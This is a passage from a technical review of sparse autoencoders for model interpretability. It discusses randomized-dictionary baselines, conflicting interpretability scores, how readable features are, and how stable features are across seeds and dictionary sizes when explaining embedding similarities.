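In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary instead. One baseline used fixed random decoder directions. A second trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third used fixed random encoder templates, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

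They compared the dictionaries on several tasks. For classification, they picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measured its accuracy. For editing, they replaced some of the features active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

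| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a near-random decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. They took the best baseline on each task, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Across designs, layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three training runs each. At layer 19, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so that test couldn't separate good dictionaries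 from bad ones.

The near-random decoder can also partly align with underlying factors. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular unit vector learned in training. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any factor, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has virtually no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given factor, but a feature may be useful without being that close.

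Its high interpretability score is also less surprising because the score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and here the encoder was free to learn. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score can therefore detect random activations but not random directions. This is a serious gap in studies of similarity, because the cross terms depend on the directions. The specificity measure used on the satellite embeddings had the same weakness.

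Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the underlying factors either. Korznikov and colleagues simulated embeddings with 3,200 known factors in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the factors, almost all of them common ones. Missing a rare factor barely lowers average reconstruction accuracy, but it could matter a great deal for the few inputs that share it.

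### When two scores disagree

Different interpretability scores don't always rank dictionaries in a similar order, which suggests that interpretability isn't a single property. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared scores on 27 combinations of image encoder, dataset and SAE design, and found that their description-based score didn't correlate with the monosemanticity score. They computed the description-based score by simulation. They divided each image into 16 patches, had one model caption every patch, and had another predict the feature's activation on each patch from the caption and the feature's description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

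They also applied both scores to the raw dimensions of the image model DINOv2, without an SAE, using photographs of birds.

| Layer | Monosemanticity, SAE | Monosemanticity, raw | Description score, SAE | Description score, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.349 | 0.276 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.297 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.397 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.299 | 0.297 |

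The raw dimensions did better on monosemanticity and the SAE features did better on descriptions, although at layer 2 there was almost no difference on either. The final layer gives the most reliable comparison, because at the earlier layers most of the 200 raw dimensions had no usable description score. The layer 2 figure is based on only 19 dimensions.

The monosemanticity result may simply reflect how often the features are active, rather than their quality. Chiaburu and colleagues divide the weighted sum of similarities by the number of image pairs, not by the total weight. In the example with three images, this lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.25. Adding seven images that don't activate the feature lowers it to 0.02, even though the images that do activate it are the same. Their version therefore gives lower scores to features that are rarely active. In all nine combinations of encoder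 and dataset, the scores of the three SAE designs followed the share of activations that were non-zero, which was about 50%, 20% and 0.8%. Raw dimensions are almost never zero, which gives them an advantage.

The two scores do disagree, but this is weak evidence that raw dimensions have more coherent meanings. The type of SAE in the table was also unusually dense, with about half its features active on each patch. Sparser dictionaries might compare differently with raw dimensions.

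### What makes a feature readable

Colin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on six image models and showed participants the images that most activated a feature, with heat maps marking where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, while others described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

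| Model | Score for finding the feature (50 = chance) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 |

More capable models did not have more readable features. The interpretability score had a rank correlation of −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet and −0.54 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions, but neither was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability and performance as largely unrelated, but six models are too few to show that. The data are better evidence against a strong positive relationship than against a moderate negative one.

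Two other properties did predict the score. Locality, which is high if a feature is active in a small part of the image, had a correlation of 0.91 with the score. Agreement with people on coarse similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had a correlation of 0.84 on human judgements of THINGS objects and 0.71 on a second dataset, where it wasn't significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't predict the score. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) note that fine-grained agreement is high in all the models. With so little variation between models, a correlation would be hard to detect.

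The result for coarse similarities suggests that an interpretability score partly measures how much a model resembles the people who rate its features. People find features easier to understand if the model groups things as they do. The similarities that most need explaining are those that differ from human ones, and features may be harder to understand there.

Participants' own confidence was a poor guide. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

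### Do averages hide a useful minority?

Most of these results compare averages over whole dictionaries. A defender of SAEs can reply that if a few hundred of the 16,000 features are both clear and influential, a researcher can use those and ignore the rest.

The evidence supports the first half of this reply. In Paulo and Belrose's results, features scored 64% on average, but a third scored above 80% and about one in seven scored below 30%. The selection experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that some features steer much better than most.

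It is less clear that the readable features are also the ones that influence the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found good steering features by their effect on the output, without using interpretability scores. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research by themselves, several agents found features whose activations separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

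A minority of features can also score highly without the encoder having learned its templates. Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of features with random templates scored above 0.7. At that rate, a dictionary of 73,728 features would contain about 22,000 such features. Selecting the best-scoring features therefore proves little unless they do better than the best features of a random dictionary.

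Korznikov and colleagues consider the related defence that features work in groups even if single features mean little. When they classified with five features instead of one, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.849 and the best baseline scored 0.797. They regard this gap as too small to support the defence. But it is larger than the gap for single features, so learning may help more when features are combined, as they are in a similarity score.

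Colin and colleagues come closest to examining an influential minority of features. For each image, they tested the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision, and people located these well above chance in every model, so influential features can be readable. The study didn't include less influential features, so it can't show whether readability and influence are correlated.

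The missing experiment for similarity is to remove each feature in turn from a sample of embeddings, count how many nearest neighbours change, and correlate this count with the feature's interpretability score. Repeating this on a dictionary with a random encoder would show how much of any correlation arises by chance.

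## Whether different dictionaries give the same explanation

Even if a dictionary preserves a model's rankings and has readable features, its explanation of a similarity might be only one of several. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the same embeddings give the same dot products, cosines and rankings, so neither the replacement test nor any other test based on similarity scores can distinguish them. But they may list different shared features for the same two inputs.

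### A tree beside a sidewalk

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues imagine someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". An SAE can do something similar. Let $t$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "tree" and "sidewalk". A text that mentions both has the embedding $t + s$, and a text that mentions only a tree has the embedding $t$. Their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 0.71.

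A combined feature would have the direction $c = (t+s)/\sqrt{2}$, and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ would rebuild the text that mentions both. Adding a "no sidewalk" feature with direction $-s$ would turn this into a lone tree. All the dictionaries in this table rebuild both texts exactly:

| Dictionary | Text with both | Text with only a tree | Shared-feature terms | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
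| tree, sidewalk | tree, sidewalk | tree | 1 | 0 |
| tree, sidewalktree | sidewalktree | tree | 0 | 1 |
| sidewalktree, no sidewalk | sidewalktree | sidewalktree, no sidewalk | 2 | −1 |

The dot product is 1 in every row, but the explanations differ. Depending on the dictionary, the texts share a "tree" feature (Jaccard overlap 0.5), no features (0), or a "sidewalktree" feature (0.5).

Neuroscientists face a general form of this problem. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the responses of individual neurons determine the distances between a population's response patterns, but different sets of neurons can produce the same distances. Neuroscientists can record the neurons, whereas an SAE's features are only estimates, so researchers need a reason other than these distances to prefer one dictionary.

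Sparsity is the usual reason to expect separate features for trees and sidewalks, but here it favours the combined feature, as it does in feature absorption. The dictionary learns the separate features instead only if it has no room for all three features and trees and sidewalks often appear apart.

### Changing only the random seed

To see how much an SAE's random starting weights matter, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Feature numbering doesn't correspond across SAEs, so they matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the encoder templates and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in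 both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained with different seeds on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. With seven more seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

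Unshared features had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were very clear. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE activated on fragments inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. Two legal texts might therefore share a citation feature in one dictionary while the other dictionary has no such feature.

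### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes, mainly on GPT-2 Small. They copied features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the copy duplicated it. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE of 768 features.

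Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller ones and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two for every input. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one for every input. A blue square and a blue circle then share the "blue" feature in the small dictionary but no feature in the large one.

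To look for such combinations, they trained another SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. This "meta-SAE" broke the direction for "Albert Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may well leave out some of what the "Einstein" direction represents.

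The method could help explain cross terms. If the features for two physicists have no activations in common but their directions overlap, a meta-SAE might trace the overlap to a shared "scientist" part.

### When only one dictionary is possible

Peng and colleagues argue that this instability is compatible with a single set of underlying factors. Their postulate is that every embedding is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$, where $A$ contains $M$ directions of length one and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero activations, none of them negative. Their uniqueness theorem has two main conditions:

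- **Distinct descriptions.** There is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Two different descriptions with up to $K$ features each can then never give the same embedding.
- **Rich inputs.** Every set of $K$ factors occurs together in some inputs, and their activations vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

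Suppose another dictionary also rebuilds every embedding exactly and gives distinct descriptions. Peng and colleagues proved that its limit on active features can't be below $K$. If it has $M$ features and the same limit $K$, it is the same dictionary with its features reordered. If it has fewer than $M$ features, some inputs need at least $2K$ of them. Intuitively, a "sidewalktree" feature makes one view easier to describe, but describing any isolated tree then also requires "no sidewalk".

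The conditions exclude some of the problem cases. No shape is both blue and red, so the coloured shapes aren't rich inputs, and the nine-feature dictionary can use fewer active features. A dictionary with "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree" fails the other condition when $K$ is at least two, because it can describe the same text in two ways. But we can't use the theorem to certify any particular SAE, because real inputs also have properties that exclude each other (a word can't begin with both A and B) and SAEs don't rebuild embeddings exactly.

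Peng and colleagues also proved a "recovery principle" for smaller, inexact dictionaries. It applies if each factor sometimes appears without each of the others, the activations vary enough and the sparsity is right. A dictionary whose error is close to the lowest possible for its size must then contain approximate versions of the most common factors. The guarantee is weak, because it may cover a shrinking share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. But it leads to testable predictions. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both sets of texts.

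### How many features reappear

They tested these predictions on two current embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. To match two dictionaries, they linked every pair of directions with a cosine of at least 0.7, then found the largest possible one-to-one matching. They called a feature persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE, the largest of which had 131,072 features. They also matched features by the correlation between their activations.

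| Persistent features in 4,096-feature SAEs | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Direction cosine at least 0.7 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Activation correlation at least 0.7 | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Direction cosine at least 0.7, with 128 active features instead of 32 | 58.7% | 63.6% |

In every row, most features persisted, but the definition of a match and the sparsity changed the result by up to 14 percentage points. SAE size had a larger effect. Among SAEs with 32,768 features, 48.5% of Gemini features and 38.9% of Nemotron features persisted, even though there were only two larger SAEs to match.

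Changing the seed gave a similar pattern. Two Gemini SAEs with 4,096 features each matched on 87.0% of them, but two with 32,768 each matched on only 54.5%. This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. Their 30% came from a much larger dictionary and a stricter rule, which also required the encoder templates to match, so the two sets of results conflict less than the figures of 30% and 70% suggest.

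Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-feature SAEs on five different text collections. Between 26% and 59% of features had matches, depending on which two collections were compared. At most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) had matches, and the share was usually close to zero. Discarding any match where either feature had another candidate above 0.7 barely changed the SAE results (25% to 57%).

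The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because components with similar variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for explaining similarities. The "sidewalktree" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "sidewalk", so by this standard the dictionary of "tree" and "sidewalk" completely matches the dictionary of "tree" and "sidewalktree". Yet the two texts share a feature in only one of these dictionaries. The activation results are more relevant because they depend on which inputs have each feature.

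### Features that disappear and return

Features for the first letters of words show how an explanation can change with dictionary size. In the smallest Gemini SAE, with 512 features, a single feature was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 features, the best feature for the letter A was active on only 24% of "ab" words and 34% of "ap" words, and most of these words had a separate "ab" or "ap" feature instead. With 131,072 features, an A feature was again active on most of them (95% and 93%), alongside the "ab" and "ap" features. "About" and "apple" would therefore probably share an A feature in the smallest and largest dictionaries but not in the middle one.

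Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned directions that mix several underlying factors. A dictionary without room for all of A, "ab" and "ap" uses fewer features by mixing A into the other two. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active features, so too strict a limit on active features may be the main cause. This could also explain why Leask and colleagues found combined features in large dictionaries, since their GPT-2 SAEs had only about 35 to 44 active features at every size.

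If molecules do split up in larger dictionaries, cross terms should shrink, and shared features would account for more of each similarity score. The median cosine between the Gemini directions for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072, but so far the evidence covers only this small family of features.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Features that don't reappear in other dictionaries may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with a different seed. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. The researchers then removed either a set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones were rarely active. Removing the stable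 features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more.

The individual unstable features varied unpredictably between seeds, but together they spanned a similar space each time. A simulation shows how this can happen. The researchers built embeddings from 100 known factors in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the factors confined to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because SAEs trained with different seeds divided the plane differently.

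For similarity, this means that part of an explanation can be reproducible even when the list of shared features isn't. If $P$ projects embeddings onto the common subspace, then

$$x \cdot x' = Px \cdot Px' + (x - Px)\cdot(x' - Px')$$

The first term is the same whichever features an SAE uses to describe that subspace, so a researcher could report how much the subspace contributes to a score without claiming to know the right features inside it. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the embedding's dimensions. Subspaces that large must overlap to some extent, and attributing part of a score to so much of the embedding wouldn't explain much.

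Measuring stability can also reveal a problem that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although some still had high interpretability scores. But SAEs with more stable features can explain less of the variance. SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity.

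### Crowded directions are more stable

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features were more stable when many others pointed in similar directions. They had expected the opposite, because an SAE could divide up a crowded region in many ways. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active.

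Features in crowded regions could match more often just because there are more candidates nearby. To check, the researchers compared activations and found that matched features were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. However, all their SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

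This result complicates comparisons by shared features. A crowded feature has large cosines with its neighbours, so it can produce large cross terms, which a list of shared features omits. Such a list may therefore leave out the most for the features that reappear most reliably.

Averages can make dictionaries look more consistent than they are. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK SAEs can reach an average consistency of 0.80 with suitable design choices. In the Pythia-70M SAEs of Lim and colleagues, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.79, but only 64% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in both other seeds.

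### Why a stable feature may not drive similarity

Stability across seeds is evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one training run, but the feature may still combine several underlying factors. For example, if trees and sidewalks nearly always appear together in the training texts, dictionaries trained from different seeds may all learn a single "sidewalktree" feature instead of one feature for each.

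Matching directions also don't show that two features play the same role. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every embedding exactly. For example, one dictionary might have a feature for trees in towns and another a feature for trees in forests, both pointing along $t$. Conversely, if trees and sidewalks always appear together at equal strength, "tree" in one dictionary and "sidewalk" in another have the same activations but perpendicular directions.

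In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds have the same effect. Li removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its match, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

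Li also measured the mismatch at the layer where the features were removed:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Li predicted a pass when this error was at most 0.25, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. The best possible $r$ lowers the error only to $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so a predicted pass requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a direction cosine of 0.7 would miss this threshold even if their activations matched perfectly. Many of the matches in the stability studies may therefore be too loose to guarantee similar effects.

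These researchers didn't compare explanations of particular similarities. To do so, they could take the same pairs of documents, list the features that contribute most to each similarity score in several dictionaries, and count how often the lists agree. Agreement may be better at the top of the lists. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared activations across seeds, the weakest features, which together made up about 10% of the total squared activation, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement.

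A feature may have the same effect in every dictionary without influencing a ranking. For example, a feature that is equally active in every document would be easy to recover with any seed, but removing it from the documents would leave their dot-product ranking unchanged. A rare feature recovered with only one seed could still determine which of two nearly tied documents ranks first.
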